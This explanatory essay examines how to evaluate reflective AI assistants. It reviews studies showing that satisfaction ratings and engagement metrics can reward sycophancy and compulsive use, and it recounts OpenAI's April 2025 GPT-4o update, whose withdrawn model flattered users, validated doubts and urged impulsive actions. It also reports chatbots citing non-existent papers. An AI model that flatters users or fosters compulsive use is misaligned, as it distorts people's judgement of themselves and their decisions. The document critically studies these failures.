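# How to tell whether a reflective AI assistant deepens its users' understanding

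## Assistants that ask rather than answer, and what deeper understanding means

A reflective AI assistant is a conversational program that helps a person examine a question, an experience or a decision, mostly through questions and prompts. With most chatbots built on large language models (LLMs, programs that learn to produce text from a great deal of existing text), the user asks and the chatbot answers. Some reflective assistants are for career choices or journaling, and others are for study, including ones from OpenAI and Google.

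Companies usually judge their assistants by satisfaction ratings, session length and return visits. These numbers are hard to interpret for a reflective assistant. They may rise because users understand something better, the assistant flatters them, or they keep using it when they would rather stop. Telling these cases apart requires other evidence and a clear idea of what the assistant is supposed to change in the person.

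### Three kinds of reflective assistant

Some of these assistants help with decisions, often about work or education. In *Thinking Assistants*, Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023) named this genre and built an example, Gradschool.chat, for people choosing a research direction or considering a doctorate. Each chatbot on the site held information about one professor, who had reviewed and approved it. The chatbot could answer questions about that professor, but its main purpose was to find out what the user wanted to work on, and it ended most turns with a question.

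Other assistants guide journaling by asking what happened and following up on the reply. *Reflective Computing* (Akhtar, 2026) mentions MindfulDiary, which uses an LLM to turn diary writing into a dialogue, and Echo, which asked people to explain why past experiences had been good.

Socratic study helpers are probably the most familiar kind. They lead a student towards an answer through questions, as Socrates does in Plato's dialogues. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes thinking assistants and the study modes in ChatGPT and Gemini as similar initiatives. The kinds of assistant overlap in practice, since a student may well use a study helper to decide what to study, but they differ a good deal in what counts as a good result.

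### Reflection and understanding

Definitions of reflection usually start with the American philosopher John Dewey, who described reflective thought as active, persistent and careful consideration of a belief or an experience in light of its grounds and consequences. Someone who restates an opinion at length, with feeling, is not reflecting in Dewey's sense until they ask what supports it or what follows from it.

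Donald Schön, who studied how skilled professionals think, also distinguished two kinds of reflection by when they happen. Reflection-in-action happens during a task, usually because something unexpected has come up. For example, a teacher sees that an explanation is failing and changes it on the spot. Reflection-on-action happens afterwards, when the teacher goes back over the lesson and draws a conclusion from it. Bentvelzen, Woźniak and colleagues (2022) report in *Revisiting Reflection in HCI* that this account has become dominant in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, with 70% of the papers that defined reflection using Schön's terms. His account fits journaling well, but Dewey's wider definition is a better fit for choosing a graduate school, because that choice lies in the future.

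Neither definition clearly separates reflection from similar kinds of thinking. *An exploration of the nature and assessment of student reflection* describes its relation to critical thinking as somewhat circular, because some scholars define critical thinking as reflective thinking, while people who reflect use critical skills such as analysis and evaluation. Reflection also resembles rumination, which is repetitive, negative thinking about oneself. Bentvelzen and colleagues cite research in which self-tracking led some users into cycles of rumination. Someone who spends an hour thinking intensely about their own life could be reflecting or ruminating, so the amount of thinking that an assistant prompts is a poor guide to its value.

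Reflection is an activity, and understanding is one of its possible results. A person who understands something can explain it, connect it to other things, apply it and question it on their own. The feeling that something has become clear often accompanies understanding but can arise without it, and a good question may well leave a person better informed but less certain.

Researchers who build systems for reflection have often skipped these distinctions. An earlier review by Baumer and colleagues found that HCI work often referred to reflection without defining or evaluating it. According to Akhtar, this problem persists, and many papers report usage, satisfaction or changes in behaviour but not whether or how people reflected.

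Akhtar's own review looks at how systems are designed. It covers 134 interactive systems described between 1996 and 2026 in publications of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computing research. Akhtar and a second coder scored each system from 0 to 2 on seven qualities, including the depth of reflection it supports. To get the top score on depth, a system needed a mechanism that asks the user why, or what else might be the case. Only 12 of the 134 had one. Another 64 stopped at helping people recall or describe something, and 58 did not aim for any depth of reflection. Only 22 systems had the user's reflection as their primary aim, and just 8 of those provided a scaffold (a prompt or structure that supports someone's thinking and is meant to become unnecessary) that went beyond description. Conversational systems did comparatively well, with 4 out of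 7 reaching the top score.

Akhtar hand-picked the systems from personal knowledge of the field, earlier reviews and the references of papers already in the set, so 12 in 134 is not an estimate of how common such designs are. Most of the recent entries are AI systems that Akhtar chose as examples of assisted writing and decision-making, which makes the set a weak guide to today's study modes. The two coders' initial agreement on depth was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is conventionally good enough for tentative conclusions. The scores describe designs as the published papers present them, and Akhtar acknowledges that a system's score may not match how deeply its users thought.

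### Three possible gains, and who holds the answer key

When an assistant gets its users to think, they could learn about a subject, understand themselves better, or examine a decision better than they otherwise would have. An evaluator has to assess these gains separately because each requires different evidence.

Knowledge of a subject is the easiest to check. If a student has worked through why the Earth has seasons, a teacher can write questions about it in advance, including one about a planet with no tilt, and mark the replies. The right answers exist before the student sits down, and people who know the subject will mostly agree about them. (Mostly, because the interpretation of a poem is also a subject.)

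Insight into oneself has no such list. If someone concludes after a month of guided journaling that they have always picked jobs to please their father, no examiner can look up whether this is true. Friends may find it plausible, but they see only part of the person's life. Later choices may fit the theory because the person has started to act it out. The theory can also come from the assistant. The second coder in Akhtar's review noticed that seven of the systems inferred the user's inner state and offered no way to dispute the inference. The inference could then displace the user's own memory of how they had felt, and a user who repeated it would sound insightful whether or not it was accurate.

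An assessor can examine how someone reached a decision: whether they considered real alternatives, got the relevant facts right, and can say what would change their mind. The outcome is a less reliable guide. A carefully considered doctorate can go wrong because the supervisor moves abroad, a careless choice can end happily, and nobody can observe the option the person turned down. Two people with the same facts may also be right to choose differently because they want different things, so the assessor has to apply these criteria with judgement rather than check decisions against an answer key.

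Gradschool.chat shows that some parts of a decision can be checked. Park and colleagues checked the 146 papers that the chatbots had recommended and found that four, all in one conversation, did not exist or were listed with the wrong authors. This error rate of just under 3% covers only the chatbots' answers and doesn't measure whether their questions helped anyone.

Every reflective assistant is hard to evaluate for the same reason. An expert can grade an answer as soon as the assistant gives it, but the effect of a question is on the user's understanding, and it may not show until the student meets an unfamiliar problem or the applicant talks to the professor. Evaluators therefore fall back on proxies such as thumbs-up ratings and session length, which are easy to record and stand in for something that is hard to observe.

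A good proxy needs construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. A spelling test can measure spelling accurately, but it has low construct validity if a school reports the result as "writing ability". Similarly, a count of thumbs-up clicks may be exact but still be a poor measure of understanding.

### The evidence on Thinking Assistants

Park and colleagues tested their idea twice, in the laboratory and in public. Their systems ran on OpenAI models that have since been replaced, so the results are of historical interest as evidence about the technology. The methods are still instructive because the two tests used different measures, which did not agree.

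For the laboratory study, Park and colleagues recruited 80 adults online and asked them to think about whether professional success or work-life balance mattered more for their next five years. They randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions. One group wrote in an empty text box, a second talked to a chatbot that only asked questions, and a third talked to one that only gave advice. The fourth talked to a chatbot that did both, offering considerations and then asking about them, which they call informed inquiry. Two raters who did not know the conditions counted the distinct reasons and strategies in each text. After two participants were excluded, people in the informed-inquiry group had significantly more of these than people in any other group.

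The participants also reported how deeply they had thought, whether they had gained new insights, and whether they had become more aware of their own values. Their answers did not differ significantly between the four groups. Park and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the well-documented weakness of self-assessment, citing earlier work in which people's self-ratings correlated only 0.29 on average with external standards.

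That explanation may be right, but others also fit the data. With about 20 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in self-ratings. The count of reasons is also flawed, because people with the text box could stop after 30 words and five minutes, while those with a chatbot had to exchange at least ten messages, which gave them more room to mention reasons. Comparisons among the three chatbots are fairer in this respect. Someone could still raise their count by taking up a suggestion the chatbot had just made, although the advice-only group also had plenty of suggestions and scored lower. In a follow-up, 12 new raters compared conversations from the question-only and informed-inquiry groups and saw no significant difference in how much effort users put into their replies. The study is decent evidence that informed questions lead people to voice more reasons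 during a conversation. Nobody checked whether the reasons were good or whether participants could still produce them the next day.

The public test recorded much less about users' thinking. Between 3 and 10 November 2023, 173 people held 223 conversations on Gradschool.chat. After every three messages, users had to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to continue. Park and colleagues collected 179 of these ratings, of which 116 were positive, so they reported in their summary that participants responded positively to about 65% of the responses. Anyone who left before the first rating request gave no rating.

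Many users had not come to reflect. In 150 of the 223 conversations, the user revealed nothing personal, not even a research interest, and typically asked about three questions concerning the professor before leaving. Some resented the format, and one wrote, "Why do you keep asking me questions?" A thumbs-up from such a user may mean that the chatbot found the right paper, while a negative rating may mean that it withheld a plain answer, which is roughly what its designers intended. The 65% figure mixes these verdicts with the effects of whatever reflection took place, so it is not a success rate for deepening understanding. Park and colleagues list among the study's limitations its reliance on self-reports and immediate feedback, and its lack of attention to the quality and long-term effect of users' reasoning.

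They did find that users gave better ratings when the conversation focused on their own work. The questions may have helped users think, or users may simply have enjoyed talking about themselves, particularly with an encouraging partner. Gradschool.chat was designed to be encouraging, and its feedback affirmed that users could meet the high standards it described. In an interview, an undergraduate recalled that the chatbot had seemed to recognise both of her projects as important, which made her "feel comfortable about my choices". If either project did not deserve this, it was sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with, flatter or validate users when that is not warranted. She could have felt just as comfortable, and rated the chatbot just as highly, whether or not the encouragement was warranted.

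## How agreement raises satisfaction ratings

One undergraduate's comfort after a chat with Gradschool.chat is an anecdote, but researchers have since run controlled experiments with several thousand people on how agreement affects users' ratings. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has also described a case in which user ratings probably helped make its product more sycophantic.

### How companies make and use the score

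The most common satisfaction score is the share of thumbs-up clicks among all clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Star ratings work similarly, with five levels. In a side-by-side comparison, the user picks one of two replies to the same message, which gives a win rate for one version of the assistant over another. Surveys may also ask how likely people are to recommend the product, from 0 to 10. The usual summary of their answers, the net promoter score, is the percentage who choose 9 or 10 minus the percentage who choose 6 or below. None of these questions mentions understanding, and the scores exclude people who don't respond.

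Companies use the scores to decide what to release. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the figures OpenAI compares in these tests.

User ratings can also supply one of the reward signals used in reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

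Training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Comparison data usually go first to a reward model, a second program that learns to predict which of two replies people will choose. A standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each reply a reward r and assumes that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people pick an agreeable reply over an equally accurate blunt one 60% of the time. The agreeable reply's reward is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training pushes the assistant towards higher reward, usually with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the original odds of the agreeable reply by e^(gap/β), where gap is the difference in reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If the assistant originally gave each reply half the time and β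 is 0.1, the new odds are about 58 to 1. The assistant then gives the agreeable reply 98% of the time, although people preferred it only 60% of the time.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises a formal analysis of this process by Shapira and colleagues. In their analysis, the direction of the drift depends on how endorsement of the user's view covaries with reward across the replies the assistant already tends to give. The assistant becomes more agreeable if the endorsing replies tend to earn more reward.

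How strongly people prefer agreement in real comparison data is less clear. Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human comparisons, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the difference varied between collections, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Some of the apparent preference for flattery is therefore a preference for accurate confirmation. Assertiveness also distorts ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are.

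### A small model of a rating

A simple equation shows how a rating can rise while understanding falls:

change in rating = a × change in understanding + b × change in feeling validated

The numbers in this example are invented. Let a be 0.3 and b be 0.6, so that users give twice as much weight to feeling validated as to understanding. Suppose a new version of an assistant lowers users' understanding by 0.5 and raises their feeling of validation by 0.7. The loss of understanding lowers the rating by 0.15 and the added validation raises it by 0.42, so the rating rises by 0.27.

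The rating would also rise by 0.27 if understanding improved by 0.9 and validation stayed the same, and a company that sees only the rating cannot distinguish these cases. If another version asks harder questions, which raises understanding by 0.5 and lowers validation by 0.4, the rating falls by 0.09. A team that always releases the highest-rated version will reject this one, even though it taught people more.

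With the weights swapped, the first version's rating would fall by 0.09, correctly warning the company. Ratings are therefore misleading only if validation and understanding move in opposite directions and b is large enough relative to a. Whether these conditions hold has to be tested empirically. The equation also makes ratings look more informative than they are, because it lets real understanding affect them directly. Actual users can respond only to how much they feel they have understood, and in the laboratory study by Park and colleagues, this feeling did not differ between groups that had voiced quite different numbers of reasons.

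### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought user feedback had probably amplified the sycophancy, because it can favour more agreeable responses. It also thought memory had worsened the problem in some cases.

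The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of tests, generally looked good. None of the evaluations used for release decisions tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. In the A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to each model before release, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released the update.

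The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the withdrawn model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

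This case is good evidence that a model can have a serious fault despite favourable A/B results, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI had changed several things at once and published no rating figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs signal contributed.

In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In the fuller account of 2 May, it added that it would include sycophancy evaluations in its release process and would block a launch over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI did not explain in either account how it would measure long-term satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period helps if users come to regret having been flattered, but does little if they never notice the flattery.

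### What agreement does to people's judgement of themselves

An experimenter can isolate the effect of agreement by giving people the same situation and varying only whether the reply takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They also found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

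In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four written scenarios, each adapted from a dispute on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's voters had ruled against the original poster in each case, but participants did not know this. Participants read a reply that either endorsed their actions or sided with the voters, then wrote a message to the other person. In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

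Participants in all three experiments rated how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows the difference between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic groups in points on a seven-point scale, with the percentage change in brackets.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
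| Scenarios, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Scenarios, with the reply credited to a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

In an exploratory analysis of the letters, Cheng and colleagues also found that 75% of people in the non-sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition.

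People nonetheless rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher. In the live chat and the experiment on tone, they also trusted the AI's competence 6 to 8% more and its integrity 6 to 9% more, and rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher. Neither a warm tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to how people judged their own conduct, although they rated the same reply more highly when they believed a human had written it.

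The non-sycophantic replies disapproved of what the user had done, and no group received a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read their attempts at neutrality as implicit approval. The difference in ratings could therefore arise because users rated agreement higher, rated criticism lower, or both. In the live chat, no one had judged the participants' real conflicts, and some participants may have been in the right. The 25% rise shows that agreement changed their view of themselves, but not that it made that view less accurate.

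### Comparing agreement with a neutral reply

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, made the missing comparison in five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. They used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o throughout. They prompted one version of the assistant to affirm users' views. For the neutral version, the model drafted a reply without instructions about taking sides, and a second pass then removed any validating language. Two of the studies added a challenging version that questioned users' views and offered counterarguments.

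In the first study, 228 people reported what support they wanted when discussing a personal problem. They valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical advice and new perspectives about equally from either.

In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem with the sycophantic or the neutral version and rated the support they had received. Ibrahim and colleagues report the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People rated the sycophantic version higher for emotional support (0.54), recognition of their strengths (0.73) and giving them confidence and clarity about next steps (0.39). For practical advice and new perspectives, the support closest to understanding, the difference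 was 0.07, which was not statistically significant. Agreement can thus raise some ratings even compared with a neutral reply.

The third study, with 592 participants, suggests that agreement may also end reflection early. After one conversation, participants who had used the sycophantic version were more likely to feel they had talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26). They also expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand them would take more effort (d = 0.18).

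In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, whereas chance would give a third. They were more likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging version more often called its advice the most objective. Each conversation lasted only three turns, so the result reflects first impressions, as many A/B comparisons do.

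### Three weeks of agreement

The fourth study was a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned them to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of the AI, or to a control group without one. People in the AI groups were to complete 12 conversations about personal topics, and about 84% of them did. The topics involved questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do some harm.

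Session after session, people who used the sycophantic version felt more understood, found the conversation more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice than people who used either of the other two versions. A product team looking only at these scores would have chosen the sycophantic version, but its other outcomes were much less favourable.

| Outcome | Sycophantic version compared with neutral |
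|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Lower: 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (d = 0.20) |
| Preference for asking close friends and family over the AI | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 (d = 0.19) |
| Intellectual humility | No detectable difference (d = 0.01) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference (d = −0.08) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No detectable difference (d = 0.06) |
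| Time spent with others | No detectable difference (d = −0.03) |
| Certainty in one's own perspective | No significant difference |

Of the outcomes the trial measured, intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong, is the closest to deeper reflection. The higher-rated version did not increase it, but the neutral version did no better. The trial also did not test what participants understood about their situation.

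The drop in social satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered this measure as exploratory. They think the AI raised the standard by which people judged conversations with other humans. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and the smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they didn't randomly assign how understood people felt.

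The result for certainty may also help explain why participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues became more convinced that they were right. In the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic version were more certain than those with the challenging version, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one. In another study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. Part of the effect in the earlier experiments probably came from criticism making people less sure of themselves. This is an inference, because the studies used different questions and situations.

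### Whether users notice the bias

Users may not be able to tell when an assistant is merely taking their side, so a company may not be able to correct for this by adding a survey question about fairness. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, who saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues also often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

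*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes experiments in which people talked to chatbots about politics. In the first, 1,083 people talked to GPT-4o, which validated their view of gun control, questioned it, discussed the subject without special instructions, or talked about cats and dogs instead. The second used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made them more certain, while disagreeable chatbots reduced both. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots, which also inflated their sense of being better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

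These effects come from chatbots explicitly instructed to agree or disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann, two economists who reviewed the work, note that the standard models had no effect on political attitudes and that the instructed ones shifted them only sometimes.

In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated validation from factual argument. Some chatbots supported or opposed the user with facts, and others simply validated or disagreed. One-sided facts drove the change in how extreme and certain users' views were, whereas validation drove enjoyment. What people enjoyed was therefore largely separate from what changed their minds, which is close to the division in the rating equation. The result also suggests that an assistant could be warm and still give users both sides.

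Asking directly about flattery may work better than asking about bias. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than mild ones (d = 2.32). The difference was large for uncritical agreement (2.17) and much smaller for excitement (0.46). People may find it harder to spot the moderate agreement typical of ordinary products.

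### Whether more agreement keeps raising ratings

In the rating equation, b is fixed, so each additional unit of validation raises the rating by the same amount. Two other studies suggest that more validation eventually stops raising ratings.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, a baseline version had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. After 200 people discussed policy questions with them, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. The accuracy-first version also scored lower on respect and trust. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the baseline.

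The ordinary version was already quite accommodating. On a truthfulness test where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, it ended up correct 59.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the accuracy-first version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. In a separate study, 198 people revised their emails with feedback from one of the four versions. The final emails did not differ detectably in quality, despite the lower ratings in the discussions, but the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

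People's confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one, which is awkward for a company that wants to encourage reflection. Some people whose confidence fell may have discovered a real weakness in their view, but Naveed and Fain didn't assess whether the loss of confidence was justified.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a simple conflict between agreement and good judgement. The researchers gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided without an AI, after chatting with an ordinary model, or after chatting with a more sycophantic one.

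The ordinary model offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, chatting with it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations and, where a correct answer existed, improved accuracy by 0.12. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% had expected the opposite effect on choices. Chatting probably had these effects because an agreeable model still mentions facts and considerations that the user had missed. In the equation, understanding and validation can both go up.

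Users rated the more sycophantic model as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Their choices also converged less with this model than with the ordinary one, though they were no further apart than when people decided alone.

Taken together, the experiments suggest that ratings rise as an assistant moves from criticism or strict neutrality to the ordinary agreeableness of commercial models, then flatten or fall as it agrees more. The favourable A/B tests of the GPT-4o update fit this pattern less well, since users seemed to like a model that OpenAI soon judged too sycophantic. The experiments also used different tasks, and people may want more agreement about a family quarrel than about an investment portfolio. For a reflective assistant, the range below ordinary agreeableness matters most, because this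 is where making the assistant more questioning would lower its ratings.

### What ratings are still good for

Ratings do catch real failures. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users can often see the problem, such as when the assistant misreads the question, repeats itself, or is rude. The participants who marked down the excessively sycophantic model in the decision experiment also gave useful information. But ratings are most reliable for faults that users can see when they rate. Users may not notice an invented reference until someone looks for the paper, and a one-sided account of a quarrel may never look faulty to the person it favours.

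Users who give a low rating should also be asked why. A short comment box can distinguish those who dislike being questioned, as some did on Gradschool.chat, from those who found a defect such as an invented paper.

Feeling supported arguably also has value of its own. Someone who has just lost a parent may want company more than a counterargument, and an evaluator has no good reason to call that preference a mistake. Participants in the three-week trial felt better after sycophantic conversations, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional well-being between the three AI groups, so there is little evidence of a lasting benefit. A company that values support can measure it as support and report it separately from understanding.

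Support and challenge may be compatible. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the accuracy-first version for disagreeing with them or for how it disagreed, because their instructions changed both. If the manner was the problem, a more tactful assistant could challenge its users just as much with a smaller drop in ratings. An experiment that kept the objections the same and varied only their wording would help settle this.

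## Why session length and return visits are ambiguous

Satisfaction ratings come only from users who respond, but a company can log how everyone uses its assistant. The logs show what people did but not why, so a 50-minute session can be a good or bad sign.

### How companies compute engagement

A session is a stretch of continuous use. Software usually starts a new one when the user comes back after a set period without activity, often 30 minutes. Companies measure a session's length in minutes or in turns (one message from the user and the assistant's reply) and report the average or the median. A few very long conversations can raise the average a lot without changing the median.

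The inactivity rule is awkward for a reflective assistant. If a user reads a hard question, thinks about it on a 40-minute dog walk, and then replies, the log shows two short sessions. If the user stares at the screen for 25 minutes before replying instead, the log shows one long session.

Daily active users are the people who use the assistant on a given day, and monthly active users are those who use it at least once in a month. Companies often divide the daily number by the monthly number. For example, if an assistant averages 20,000 daily users and has 100,000 monthly users, the ratio is 20%, so the average monthly user is active on six days out of 30.

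Retention is the share of people who started using a product at the same time and still use it after a given period. If 1,000 people first try an assistant on 1 March and 300 of them use it on 31 March, its day-30 retention is 30%. Some companies count everyone who returns on day 30 or later, which gives a higher figure for the same people. Companies also differ on whether opening the app counts as using it, so figures from two products may not be comparable.

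### What a long session or a missing return can mean

Suppose someone spends 50 minutes talking to an assistant about whether to leave their job. They may be working through the decision carefully, or the assistant's questions may be so confusing that it takes them that long to get anywhere. They may be ruminating, going over the same grievance for the sixth time. They may enjoy the conversation, which is harmless but isn't what the assistant is for. Or they may have wanted to go to bed half an hour ago and been unable to stop.

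Only the last case is compulsive use, in which the user keeps using the system even though, on reflection, they would prefer to stop or use it less. Session length can't establish this because it depends on the user's preference. A transcript may show a user repeating a grievance for the sixth time, but it usually won't show that they wanted to be asleep.

Return visits are just as hard to interpret. A user who never comes back may have found the assistant useless, forgotten about it, or settled their question and acted on the answer. A user who returns the next day with the same question may be thinking about it more deeply or may have made no progress the first time. If an assistant is meant to become unnecessary, like a scaffold, its successes will tend to lower its retention.

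Whether a usage pattern is good therefore depends on the kind of assistant. People choosing a graduate school might use an assistant heavily for two weeks and never again, so low day-30 retention would be no cause for concern. It would be more worrying for a journaling assistant, since most people who keep a journal intend to continue.

### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

Session length can mislead even a company that only wants to make its users happy. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten a whole bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

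Their mathematical model is about feeds of posts and videos, but an exchange with an assistant can take the place of an item in the feed. Each user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self, which share control over whether to continue. Four quantities describe the session:

- v is the average value of an exchange to the deliberate self while that self is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the same time.
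- q is the probability, after each exchange, that the deliberate self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an exchange appeals to the impulsive self. When it does, the user goes straight on to the next exchange without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness".

A session has two phases. At first the deliberate self is getting something out of it. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) exchanges on average, and each is worth v − W more than the alternative. Then the deliberate self has had enough, but the user carries on for as long as each exchange appeals to the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) exchanges on average. Each of these costs the user W, because they gain nothing and give up the alternative. Adding the two phases together gives

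expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the expected benefit is negative, the deliberate self decides not to start a session at all, and the length is zero.

The table uses invented numbers to compare two assistants that differ only in how much they make users want to keep talking. Assistant B might, for example, end every reply with a teasing hint about the user's personality.

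| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an exchange (v) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Value of the alternative (W) | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that the deliberate self wants more (q) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that the impulsive self carries on (p) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Expected session length, in exchanges | 11 | 14 |
| Expected benefit | 4 | 1 |

Sessions with B are 27% longer than sessions with A but give the user a quarter of the benefit. A could also reach an average of 14 exchanges by holding the deliberate self's interest for longer. This would happen if q rose to about 0.923 and nothing else changed, and the benefit would then rise from 4 to 5.5. A company that sees only session length cannot tell this improvement to A from a switch to B.

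If the company behind B keeps increasing p, sessions get longer until p reaches about 0.83, where they average 15 exchanges and the user's net benefit is zero. Just beyond that point, the user stops using the assistant. In the logs, engagement climbs steadily and then one of the most engaged users disappears, which Kleinberg and colleagues liken to going "cold turkey".

Moreishness isn't always harmful, because what draws people in may also be worth more to them. If each exchange in the example were worth 1.5 + 0.4p, the benefit would rise from 5 when p is 0 to 6 when p is 0.5, then fall to 4.2 when p is 0.8, while session length would rise throughout. Longer sessions would therefore go with more benefit up to some point and less after it, and we couldn't find that point from session lengths alone.

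The model assumes that users can predict how much a visit will benefit them on average, and that they stay away if it will do them more harm than good. Real users may predict badly and keep returning even when the visits harm them on balance. The model also leaves out how past use can strengthen a craving, which is central to economic models of addiction. On the other hand, continuing a conversation usually means typing something, which takes more effort than letting the next video play, so the impulsive self may have less influence over a chatbot user. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the deliberate self's preferences as the user's real ones. Most people would probably accept this for the potato chips, but it is less obvious that an evening of enjoyable, aimless conversation was a mistake.

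### Evidence on compulsive use

The best-known trial on how often people use chatbots compulsively is easy to misread. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly varied the type of conversation and features such as the chatbot's personality and whether people typed or spoke, but these conditions had no significant effects on the outcomes.

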